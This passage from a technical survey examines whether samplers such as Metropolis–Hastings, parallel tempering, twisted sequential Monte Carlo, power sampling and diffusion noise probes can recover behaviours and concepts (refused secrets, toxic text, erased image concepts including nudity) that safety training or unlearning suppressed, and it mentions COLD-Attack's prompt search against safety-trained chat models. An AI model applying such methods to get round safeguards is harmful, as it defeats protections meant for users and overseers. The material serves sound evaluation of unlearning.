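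In 14 of the 18 combinations, sampling recovered more from indirect questions than from direct ones. If the suppressed fact is someone's country of citizenship, for example, an indirect question might ask for the continent. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning blocks direct access to a fact but leaves related knowledge intact. This fits the earlier argument for varying the prompt, but a continent is also much easier to guess than a country, so guessing could explain part of the difference.

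## Tempered and Langevin samplers for text

Repeated sampling starts every answer from scratch, so a failed draw doesn't help the next one. Physicists and statisticians often use samplers that keep a current candidate and repeatedly change it. These samplers can work with distributions that can't be drawn from directly, including the tempered distribution over whole answers described earlier. But a sampler that accurately follows the model's own distribution can't produce a suppressed behaviour more often than the model does. Recovering the behaviour faster requires sampling from a different distribution, and choosing one usually requires knowing what to look for.

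### Propose, compare, accept or reject

The standard recipe is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Let $\pi$ be the distribution to sample from and $x$ the current answer. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a changed answer $x'$ from some proposal distribution $q(x' \mid x)$.
2. Compute the acceptance probability

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\, q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

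3. Move to $x'$ with probability $A$. Otherwise stay at $x$ and count it again.

The $q$ terms correct for changes that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. Over many steps, the share of time the sampler spends at each answer approaches that answer's probability under $\pi$, and the number of steps this takes is called the mixing time. The sampler uses the two target probabilities only as a ratio, so it doesn't have to compute the sum over all possible answers that makes whole-answer tempering hard.

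For text, a common proposal cuts the current answer at a random position and has the model write a new ending. Dorman and colleagues use this proposal, which comes from statistical physics. Suppose all answers have the same length and the target $\pi(x)$ is the model's distribution $p(x)$ multiplied by a factor $g(x)$. The model's probability for the new ending then appears in both $\pi(x')$ and $q(x' \mid x)$ and cancels, which leaves the acceptance probability $A = \min\{1, g(x')/g(x)\}$. The sampler therefore needs only the model's text, not its token probabilities, if the user can supply the start of an answer.

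If $g$ is 1 everywhere, the sampler accepts every proposal and is just a slow way to sample from the model. In the door code example from the first section, the opening "The code is" had one chance in 100,000, and the right code came up once in 110,000 draws. To get from a 20-token refusal to the code, the sampler must cut before the first token, which happens once in 20 steps, and then draw both the rare opening and the right code. That takes about 2.2 million steps on average, compared with 110,000 independent draws.

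### Gradient steps with noise

When the candidates are points in a continuous space, the slope of the log-probability shows which way to move. A Langevin sampler takes a small step uphill and adds random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla \log \pi(x_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\; \xi_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The noise keeps the sampler from climbing the nearest peak and staying there. If the steps are small, the sampler visits points roughly in proportion to $\pi$, and a Metropolis–Hastings test after each step removes the remaining error. Sampling at temperature $T$ means dividing $\log \pi$ by $T$, so a higher $T$ makes the noise stronger relative to the slope.

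Text doesn't allow small steps, because there is no token halfway between "yes" and "no". Two methods get around this by representing tokens as continuous quantities. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives each position a score for every token in the vocabulary, applies Langevin steps to those scores, and converts them into tokens at the end. In MuCoLa, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) move the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) and map each one to a real token.

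Both methods need gradients, which require access to the weights. They also lose the guarantee of sampling from the intended distribution, because the value a network computes for a blend of tokens can be far from the probability of the text the blend is rounded to. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* avoids this problem by keeping the tokens discrete, though it samples prompts rather than answers. Its method picks a random position, uses the gradient only to suggest a replacement token, and then applies the Metropolis–Hastings test.

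### Crossing from one peak to another

A sampler that makes small changes can get stuck. Suppose there are three candidates in a row. The outer two are equally probable, and the middle one is less probable by a factor of $e^{-B}$, where $B$ is the height of the barrier. At each step, the sampler proposes moving left or right with equal chance. At temperature $T$ it accepts a move from an outer candidate to the middle with probability $e^{-B/T}$, and it always accepts a move out of the middle. Getting from one end to the other then takes $4e^{B/T} + 2$ steps on average:

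| Barrier | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B = 12 | 650,000 steps | 1,600 steps | 82 steps |
| B = 24 | 106 billion steps | 650,000 steps | 1,600 steps |

The time a sampler takes to cross between two probability peaks grows exponentially with the energy barrier between them divided by the temperature. For a sampler that changes one word at a time, a refusal and a full answer are two such peaks, separated by garbled mixtures of the two. Regenerating the whole ending avoids the garbled text, but the sampler can then reach the full answer only after the model proposes the suppressed opening, which may take a long time.

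Simulated tempering lets a single sampler's temperature move randomly up and down a ladder of settings. It crosses barriers while hot and yields usable samples while cold. Parallel tempering runs one copy at each temperature and sometimes swaps the answers of two neighbouring copies. If each copy has the target $p^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 1/T$, a swap between a hot and a cold copy has the acceptance probability

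$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left[(\alpha_{\text{cold}} - \alpha_{\text{hot}})\,(\log p(x_{\text{hot}}) - \log p(x_{\text{cold}}))\right]\right\}$$

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to language models in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*. They point out that swaps take almost no extra computation, because the sampler has already computed both log-probabilities while generating the answers.

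### Why an exact sampler can't beat the model's own rate

Swaps don't change any copy's target distribution. In the long run, the copy at T = 1 therefore produces a suppressed behaviour exactly as often as the model does, no matter how many hot copies there are.

In the door code example, suppose the refusal is always the same sentence, with probability almost 1, the right answer has probability $9 \times 10^{-6}$, and all other outputs can be ignored. One copy runs cold, at T = 1, and another runs hot, at T = 2. The hot copy holds the code about 0.3% of the time, since $\sqrt{9 \times 10^{-6}} = 0.003$. When it does, a swap with the cold copy succeeds with probability 0.003 too. The code therefore reaches the cold copy about once in 110,000 attempts, and the next swap almost always sends it back. As a result, the cold copy shows the code about once in 110,000 samples, the same rate as plain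 sampling.

Tempering is useful for targets that can't be sampled directly. A language model's own distribution can be, and independent draws have no barriers to cross, so tempering isn't needed there. The high-temperature copy produces the code more often, but its answers are ordinary high-temperature samples and need a control as any others would.

### Tilting the target with a guide

Finding the behaviour sooner takes a guide: a classifier, a reward model or a program that scores answers. The sampler then aims at

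$$\pi_g(x) = \frac{p(x)\, g(x)}{Z}$$

where $g(x)$ is large for answers that the guide scores highly, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Samples from the tilted target still reveal the original rate. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, and the guide multiplies the weight of every answer that shows it by a million. The behaviour then makes up about half of the tilted distribution, so 1,000 samples contain about 500 hits. Dividing each sample by its factor gives the importance weights, which are $10^{-6}$ for a hit and 1 for a miss:

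$$\frac{500 \times 10^{-6}}{500 \times 10^{-6} + 500} \approx 10^{-6}$$

If the samples are independent, this estimate has a typical error of about 6%. Plain sampling would need about 250 million draws to match that.

The calculation depends on the guide detecting the behaviour. If it detects only a tenth of the wordings, 1,000 samples will contain about 91 hits, nearly all in those wordings. The estimate will be one in ten million, which is ten times too low, and the error would not be detectable from the samples.

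Another weakness of a yes-or-no guide is that it doesn't help the sampler before the first success, because every answer has the same score and $g(x')/g(x)$ is always 1. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother stand-in that correlates with the property of interest. For the door code, the guide could count correct digits, but it would then contain the code itself and would lead a model that never read the document to the same answer. The weighted rates would still differ, at one in 110,000 for the suppressed model and about one in 100 million for a model that can only guess. A comparison between a suppressed model and a control should therefore use weighted rates rather than counts of hits.

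Dorman and colleagues tested a tilted sampler on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. The model continued a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens, while the sampler favoured text that was hard to read according to a formula based on word and sentence length. They increased the tilt in ten stages of 40,000 steps each. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the tilted sampler estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could detect. Some estimates for the rarest texts are rough, since they still changed by nearly their full size when the number of steps doubled.

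The most extreme texts scored well without being sophisticated. One, about a friend named "Trurururu", repeated the syllable "ru" more than fifty times, and the formula treats long strings of letters as difficult words. A toxicity classifier could fail in the same way, which is a good reason to read the high-scoring samples before counting them as recovered behaviour.

### Steering partial answers

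A guide that scores only finished answers can't tell the sampler which unfinished ones to pursue. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a second function to do that. Sequential Monte Carlo writes many answers in parallel, and every so often it copies the promising ones and drops others. The "twist" function $\psi_t$ estimates how well a partial answer will score once the model has finished it. Its ideal value is the guide's average score over all possible endings:

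$$\psi_t^*(x_{1:t}) \propto \sum_{x_{t+1:n}} p(x_{t+1:n} \mid x_{1:t})\; g(x_{1:n})$$

At each step, every partial answer gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{q(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})} \cdot \frac{\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})}$$

where $q$ is the distribution that proposes the next token, and the last step uses $g$ in place of $\psi_t$. Averaging the weights at each step and multiplying the averages gives an unbiased estimate of $Z$, even if the twists are poor. If $g$ is 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for all others, $Z$ is the model's true rate.

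With ideal twists, every attempt would produce the door code. The partial answer "The code is" would score 0.9, since the right digits follow nine times in ten, and the start of a refusal would score 0. The weight at the opening would be $10^{-5} \times 0.9 = 9 \times 10^{-6}$ and all later weights would be 1, so their product would still give the true rate of about one in 110,000. But training those twists requires a checker that already contains the code, and anyone who has the code and the model's parameters can compute its probability directly. Guided samplers are more useful when recognising a behaviour is easier than producing it, as with toxic text or a program that must pass a test.

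Zhao and colleagues tried to draw toxic stories from another TinyStories model, using a toxicity classifier as a guide. An output counted only if the classifier gave it a more than 99% probability of being toxic, and plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to produce one. Plain importance sampling from the model usually found none. Resampling with learned twists eventually came close to the exact target, and also using the twists to propose tokens took orders of magnitude fewer samples to get there.

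In a second version of the toxic-story task, with a smoother target, they compared their twisted sampler with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO came closest to the target in reverse KL (0.98 against 1.11), while the twisted sampler was closer in forward KL (1.07 against 1.32). Forward KL seems more important for a search because it is mode-covering.

### Power sampling

One family of samplers uses only the model's own probabilities as a guide. Karan and Du's power sampling draws from $p^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 4$, which is equivalent to tempering the distribution over whole answers at T = 0.25. This sharpens the distribution, which is the opposite of what raising the temperature does.

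The algorithm writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens, sampling each token at a temperature of 0.25. After each block it takes ten Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there to the current end, and accepts or rejects the result. For the average answer to a competition mathematics problem, this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

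Karan and Du compare it with a model trained by GRPO on mathematics. The figures are percentages of problems solved with one answer each:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Each token at T = 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, graduate science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
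| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Between two thirds and three quarters of each gain comes from lowering the temperature. The rest comes from sharpening the distribution over whole answers instead of single tokens.

As in the earlier example of two openings, this helps with a skill whose complete answers are likely but whose first step is not the most likely one. Most suppressed behaviours are different. If the refusal is one stock sentence, raising all the probabilities to the fourth power cuts a suppressed answer's probability from $10^{-5}$ to about $10^{-20}$. The suppressed answer would become more likely than a refusal only if the refusal were spread evenly over more than about five million wordings.

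#### How much of the gain comes from the distribution

Later work made power sampling more efficient. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the original method mixes slowly because it chooses where to start rewriting uniformly at random, although the sharpened distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. Their version concentrates its rewrites at those points. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo and runs 7 to 40 times faster, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also drops the step-by-step chain and uses sampled continuations to estimate how each possible next token would affect the rest of the answer.

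Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that any of these samplers reach their target. In one Power-SMC run with 64 parallel answers, the final answers had only six distinct beginnings. Power-SMC solved 70.6% of the mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B, and lowering the temperature alone solved 63.1%. A much cruder method, which keeps the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens, solved 70.0%.

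They then fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution closely. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, since shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. The earlier samplers apparently avoided this problem because they did not converge. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, mild sharpening ($\alpha = 1.5$) increased the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, while stronger sharpening reduced it. Mild sharpening may help by removing stray errors from long answers, as a slightly lower temperature would.

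Parallel tempering improves accuracy somewhat. Theodoropoulos and colleagues ran four copies of Qwen3-8B at different levels of sharpening and solved 88.0% of the competition mathematics problems, against 85.6% for a single chain with the same computing budget. Four chains that didn't swap states solved 86.0%. On 60 harder problems from the AIME competition, swapping added only about one correct answer. Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found that earlier implementations could shorten an answer but never lengthen it again, and corrected this. Every copy uses a power of 1 or more, so none samples from a flatter distribution than the model's own. The method explores alternatives to the most likely answer, but it isn't designed to look for outputs that the model rarely produces.

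#### When the likely answer is wrong

Sharpening does less well when the right answer depends on choices the model doesn't favour. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, confirmed that power sampling raised scores on the easier mathematics set by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models. With eight attempts per problem, though, the smaller Qwen3 model solved 400 of the 500 problems using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. Power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

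They also tried changing individual tokens. Reinforcement learning had raised the same model's AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. Using the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, raised it to 18.4%. The original model doesn't rank those tokens first, so sharpening will often make them rarer. As with geometric mixing, the trained model supplies the tokens, so the result doesn't show that sampling from the original model alone would find them.

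Sharpening can also hurt when someone combines many answers. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) replaced ordinary sampling with power sampling before taking a majority vote, and accuracy fell in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. This can happen when several moderately likely paths lead to the right answer but the single most likely path leads to a wrong one, because sharpening then gives the wrong answer more votes.

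### Whether these samplers recover suppressed behaviour

None of these experiments tested a sampler on outputs that someone had deliberately suppressed, and a search found no other experiment that did. The model that Dorman and colleagues sampled from had not been through safety training. Zhao and colleagues' model rarely wrote toxic stories because it had learned from children's stories. Power sampling has improved scores on skills that no one tried to remove. The closest work is *COLD-Attack* (2024), which uses Langevin steps to search for prompts that get safety-trained chat models to comply with harmful requests. Because it changes the prompt, it doesn't measure how often the model would comply with an ordinary one.

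A direct test on a small model would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train the model on documents containing random codes, suppress the codes, and train a control model that never sees them. They could run the same guided sampler on both models and compare the weighted rates at which the codes appear. The suppressed model's rate would measure how much of the codes' original probability was left, and the control's rate would measure how much of that was guessing.

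## Adding noise to a diffusion sampler

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on image models, but not on text models. They took models from which concepts had been erased, made the sampler noisier, and counted how often the concepts came back. The concepts came back more often for most erasure methods, but the researchers also gave the noisy sampler many more tries than the ordinary one.

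### The noise term

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in nearly all of this work, denoises a latent, which is a compressed version of the image made of 16,384 numbers, rather than the pixels themselves. A decoder turns the finished latent into an image. The latent at step $t$ is part image and part noise. A schedule sets the noise's share of the variance, $1-\alpha_t$, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ decreases.

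Write $\hat\epsilon$ for the network's estimate of the noise at step $t$. DDIM, the sampler that Lu and colleagues modify, computes

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\eta^2\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \eta\,\sigma_t\,\xi_t$$

The fraction is the network's current estimate of the clean latent. The second term adds back some of the estimated noise, because the next step takes a latent that is still noisy. The third term adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_t$. The schedule fixes $\sigma_t$, and the user chooses η. Setting η = 0 makes the sampler deterministic, and η = 1 gives the usual stochastic sampler.

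Suppose the next step expects a noise variance of 0.40, and $\sigma_t^2$ is 0.06:

| Setting | Estimated noise put back | Fresh noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| η = 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| η = 1 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.400 |
| η = 1.85, DDIM formula | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.400 |
| η = 1.85, Lu and colleagues' formula | 0.289 | 0.205 | 0.494 |

The DDIM formula keeps the total amount of noise right even when η is above 1, until late in sampling, when the expression under the square root would become negative. In Lu and colleagues' printed formula for their noise probe, the second term shrinks by only $\eta\sigma_t^2$, and they take an absolute value to keep the square root real. With this formula, the latent contains more noise than the network expects when η is above 1.

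### Why the right amount of noise should change nothing

Fresh noise changes which image a particular start leads to. But if the network's estimates are exact, it doesn't change how often a church turns up over many starts. An exact estimate is the average of all the noise that could have produced the latent, and it also gives the slope of the log-probability:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x) = -\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

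Here $p_t$ is the distribution of noisy latents at step $t$. Write $s$ for the variance of the fresh noise, $\eta^2\sigma_t^2$. When the steps are small, expanding the square root in the second term shows that a noisy step equals a deterministic step plus

$$\frac{s}{2}\,\nabla \log p_t(x) + \sqrt{s}\;\xi_t$$

This is a Langevin step with $p_t$ as its target, so it leaves $p_t$ unchanged. The uphill drift changes the density by $-\nabla\cdot\left(p_t\,\tfrac{s}{2}\nabla\log p_t\right) = -\tfrac{s}{2}\nabla^2 p_t$, and the noise changes it by $+\tfrac{s}{2}\nabla^2 p_t$, so the two cancel. The deterministic part alone turns noise into images, while the Langevin part only moves latents within the distribution they already have. With exact estimates and many small steps, η = 0 and η = 1 therefore draw from the same distribution of images.

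Real samplers fall short of this even before anyone erases a concept. They take perhaps 50 steps, which aren't very small. To strengthen the prompt's influence, they also multiply the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt, often by 7.5, and the resulting estimates generally aren't exact for any distribution. Erasure adds more error because it changes the estimates for some prompts and latents without ensuring that the new estimates at one noise level fit those at the next. Fresh noise can then push a latent off its usual path into a region where the network's estimates still lead towards the erased concept.

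So if noise brings a concept back, either the estimates are inconsistent or the sampler has added noise that it doesn't compensate for and has left the model's distribution. Results obtained with excess noise need a control, as do those obtained at a high temperature.

### Correctors, tempering and excess noise

A Langevin corrector uses only the Langevin part of the step, moving the latent around for several steps at a fixed noise level before denoising continues. If the network's estimates were exact, this wouldn't change the distribution, but in practice it can correct errors left by coarse steps. It would also be an informative test of an erased model. If corrector steps made churches more common, that would mean the network's estimates at that noise level still favour churches that the usual path misses.

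Tempering replaces $p_t$ with $p_t^{1/T}$, which divides the slope by $T$. Making the noise stronger has the same effect, since a Langevin step with drift $\tfrac{s}{2}\nabla\log p_t$ and noise variance $Ts$ has $p_t^{1/T}$ as its target. In Lu and colleagues' printed formula, the drift corresponds to $s = \eta\sigma_t^2$ and the fresh noise has variance $\eta^2\sigma_t^2$, so the Langevin part of each step has temperature $\eta$. The deterministic part isn't tempered, so the final images don't follow a tempered distribution, but the probe closely resembles raising the temperature. Lu and colleagues test neither correctors nor properly tempered slopes on erased concepts.

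Excess noise can help a great deal if normal noise falls just short of producing the concept. Suppose a latent needs a push of six standard deviations in one direction to end up as a church. Noise of normal strength supplies that about once in a billion runs. With 1.85 times as much noise, the same push is 3.2 standard deviations, which happens about once in 1,700 runs. But the noise is also stronger in all the other directions, most of which only damage the picture, much as a higher temperature also makes junk tokens more likely. Lu and colleagues stopped at η = 1.85 because the images became too noisy above that value.

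### The noise probe on erased concepts

Lu and colleagues erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Besides UCE and gradient ascent, which the first section described, they tested five erasure methods:

- **ESD-x** fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture, to steer away from the concept.
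- **ESD-u** does the same to other parts of the network.
- **RECE** repeatedly finds and edits away prompt representations that would bring the concept back.
- **Task Vector** fine-tunes a copy of the model towards the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- **STEREO** searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains the model against them.

For each prompt, the noise probe made 24 images. It used six values of η from 1.0 to 1.85 (the preprint's main text says seven) and multiplied the added noise by 1.00, 1.02, 1.03 or 1.04. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, then picked the image closest to the erased concept. A separate classifier judged whether that image showed the object:

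| Method | Plain prompt | Ordinary noisy sampling, η = 1 | Noise probe, best of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 13.8% | 27.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| RECE | 4.0% | not reported | 13.0% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | not reported | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | not reported | 2.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | not reported | 1.1% |

The middle column is probably the most interesting. An exact denoiser would give about the same rate at η = 0 and η = 1, but here the rate rises four- to fourteen-fold. DDPM, the original stochastic sampler, gives nearly the same results, from 13.0% to 20.4%. Lu and colleagues don't report the unedited model's rates at the two settings, so part of the rise could come from the sampler rather than from erasure. But the unedited model should already draw most of these objects without fresh noise, so a general improvement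 from the sampler is unlikely to explain a rise that large. The rise seems more likely to come from inconsistent estimates after erasure.

The experiments lack a control model that never learned the concepts. The gradient ascent and STEREO models partly make up for this, because both yielded very few hits under the same noise and selection. The probe evidently doesn't produce churches from just any model. But both models also draw unrelated objects less well, so a model that draws normally but never learned the concept might produce somewhat more false hits than they do.

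### How much comes from extra tries

At η = 1, UCE already showed about four fifths of its gain over plain prompts, and ESD-u about half. The rest came from a combination of stronger noise, 23 extra images and a selection step, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Generating more images could by itself raise the hit rate substantially. If every prompt had the average plain rate, 24 independent images from the deterministic sampler would include at least one hit for 66% of prompts after UCE, 59% after ESD-x and 21% after ESD-u. The noise probe reached 21.9%, 30.7% and 27.7% respectively. The calculated figures are upper limits because some prompts are harder than others and CLIP has to pick the right image. Only ESD-u and STEREO exceeded their limits under the probe, so the results for the other five methods are compatible with stronger noise adding nothing beyond more chances.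 The right test would compare the probe with 24 deterministic images from 24 fresh starts, using the same selection.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* They reran the probe on 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, using only cases in which the original model drew the concept and the erased model's deterministic image didn't show it. The noise probe succeeded 4% of the time with one image per case and 39% of the time with the best of 24 images. If each image had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 24 would succeed 62% of the time, so these results can also be explained without assuming that stronger noise helped.

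They also found that erasure often fails without any added noise. In 21% of 15,600 combinations of prompt, starting noise and erasure method, the original model drew the concept properly and the erased model still did under plain deterministic sampling. After ESD-x, this happened with cats in 37% of usable cases, and the best-of-24 noise probe produced a cat in every remaining test case. After UCE, the two figures were 3% and 8%. We would expect this pattern if the probe mostly recovers concepts that plain sampling would produce with a few more starting noises. Van Gogh's style after ESD-x doesn't fit this pattern. Plain sampling still produced it in 27% of usable cases, but the probe never did in the test cases, perhaps because the detector's threshold for a successful recovery of that style was very strict.

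Picking the best of many odd images also risks picking out the detector's mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' first run, a mismatch in the sampler's code made some images with η above 1 nearly uniform, and a CLIP-based detector classified some all-black pictures as hits. They removed these pictures and regenerated the affected images. CLIP scores are especially weak evidence in Lu and colleagues' experiment, because the experiment also used CLIP to choose the images. After UCE, the probe's CLIP score rose well above that of ordinary noisy sampling, while the classifier's hit rate rose by less than four points.

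### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues use the noise probe along with other probes to distinguish two ways erasure can work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the prompt no longer steers the model to the concept, but the model could still generate it. In *destruction-based removal*, training makes images of the concept less likely whatever the prompt. If the erased concept is a church, a prompt for a church produces something similar instead.

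Two of the other probes give the model more help than noise does. Textual inversion, the input search from the first section, trains an artificial word on 100 images of the concept for 3,000 steps. Completion lets the original model perform the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, then gives the half-made image to the erased model. The last column shows how often each model correctly draws concepts that nobody erased:

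| Method | Noise probe | Textual inversion | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 21.9% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 13.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 30.7% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 27.7% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 11.0% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
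| STEREO | 1.1% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

Completion supplies the beginning of the concept, so a correctly finished image doesn't show that the erased model would start a church by itself. But every erased model gets the same kind of half-made images, and the UCE model finishes far more of them correctly than the gradient ascent model. UCE seems to act mainly on the early steps, where the prompt sets the layout, much as the refusal training in the door code example changed only the opening. This could also be why noise works better on UCE and ESD than on gradient ascent, since noise that happens to push the image towards the concept only has to get it started.

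Adding noise sometimes recovered more than the other probes did. It recovered more than textual inversion from the Task Vector models. It also beat UnlearnDiffAtk on four of the seven methods, even without the gradients that UnlearnDiffAtk uses to search for adversarial prompts. Lu and colleagues show individual cases in which noise brought back a church after both prompt searches had failed.

Another test, inpainting, is harder to interpret. The researchers covered the middle of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, even after gradient ascent. But the gap is only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier is given the whole picture, so it may be recognising the part that the model didn't draw.

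As further evidence for the split, Lu and colleagues looked at what each model generates in place of the erased concept as erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tend to produce one consistent substitute, while ESD produces more varied images. Some methods don't fit neatly into either category, though. Task Vector resists textual inversion but can still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*, and STEREO resists prompt attacks but completes a fifth of the images that the original model had denoised for 10 steps. *Avoidance* is still a reasonable description of UCE and ESD-x. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also supports this, since small changes to the weights often restored concepts erased by UCE, ESD and four other methods.

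The three methods that best resist textual inversion also draw unrelated concepts correctly only 52% to 60% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for the others. General damage to the models may explain some of this resistance, but probably not all of it. The gradient-ascent models draw unrelated concepts correctly 70% as often as UCE's. If damage were the only difference, textual inversion should recover about 50% of the erased concepts from them, but it recovers only 0.6%. However, the damage may well be greater for things that resemble the erased concept, and Lu and colleagues mention that destruction affects neighbouring concepts more.

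In the final version of their study, Lu and colleagues add a guided probe. They train a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents and use its gradient to steer every denoising step. According to a machine-written summary of that version, combining this guide with extra noise recovered 75.6% after UCE and 20.3% after STEREO, where noise alone had recovered 1.1%. As with guided text samplers, the guide contains information about the concept, so measuring how much of the 20.3% comes from the guide would require testing a model that never learned the concept.

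### A proof that holds for almost any model

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise can recover an erased concept. They assume that the deterministic sampler never reaches the concept, and that some noisy latents still contain weak signals of it that the network would follow. Adding fresh noise makes the sampler's path a random process, and a theorem about such processes shows that the path has some chance of passing near those latents. The sampler therefore has a nonzero probability of generating the concept.

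The conclusion is true, but it is also true of a model that was never trained on pictures of churches. Gaussian noise has some probability of landing in any region, however small, so a noisy sampler has some probability of producing any kind of picture, just as a softmax gives every string a positive probability. The proof doesn't estimate how large the probability is, and it assumes that traces of the concept remain, which is what the probe is meant to test.

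The assumption about the deterministic sampler is also doubtful. In the limit of small steps, and with a smooth network, this sampler maps starting noises one-to-one onto final latents. Since the starting noise can fall anywhere, the deterministic sampler also has a positive probability of reaching any region. In the experiments, it generated the erased concepts up to 4.4% of the time.

### Searching for the starting noise

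If every image has a starting noise, one can look for it by running the sampler backwards. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues did this for six concepts and nine erasure methods in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024). They took a real picture of a concept, such as a church, and inverted the erased model's denoising steps to find a starting noise that should produce that picture. They then ran the model forwards from that noise, with the picture's caption as the prompt.

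They measured how closely the result matched the original picture, in decibels, counting 25 or more as high quality. They also measured how far the starts' log-likelihoods lay from those of random noise, and divided this by the same distance for ordinary photographs. If erasure worked, this ratio should be high, because the model could draw the concept only from very unusual starts.

| Concept | Match, erased models | Match, original model | Distance ratio, erased models | Distance ratio, original model |
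| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 34.1–34.3 | 34.2 | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Parachute | 32.3–32.5 | 32.5 | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.9–29.0 | 29.0 | 1.05–1.98 | 1.98 |
| Church | 28.7–28.8 | 28.7 | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Van Gogh | 27.3–27.6 | 27.6 | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |

The erased models do almost exactly as well as the original. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the information about the concepts persists. But a test that gives every model nearly the same score may not be measuring knowledge of the concept. Inverting a smooth sampler should give near-perfect reconstruction, and the shared decoder, which erasure doesn't touch, may set the limit on quality. Besides the original model, which has the concept, the experiment needs a control model that never had it.

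In a related check, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result. The model reproduced the scrambled picture poorly, at 15 decibels, and the starting noise it needed was less likely than the noise for the intact church. Inversion therefore doesn't work equally well on every picture. But after they put the patches back in order, even this reconstruction kept about 90% of its CLIP similarity to "church", although a classifier no longer recognised a church in it. Evidently, the starting noise can carry some of the picture regardless of what the model has learned.

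The likelihood test also doesn't show how often random starts lead to a church. The likelihood of a Gaussian start depends only on its length, and in 16,384 dimensions nearly all random starts have a length close to 128. A start can therefore pass the test by having a normal length, even if only a small share of starts of that length lead to a church.

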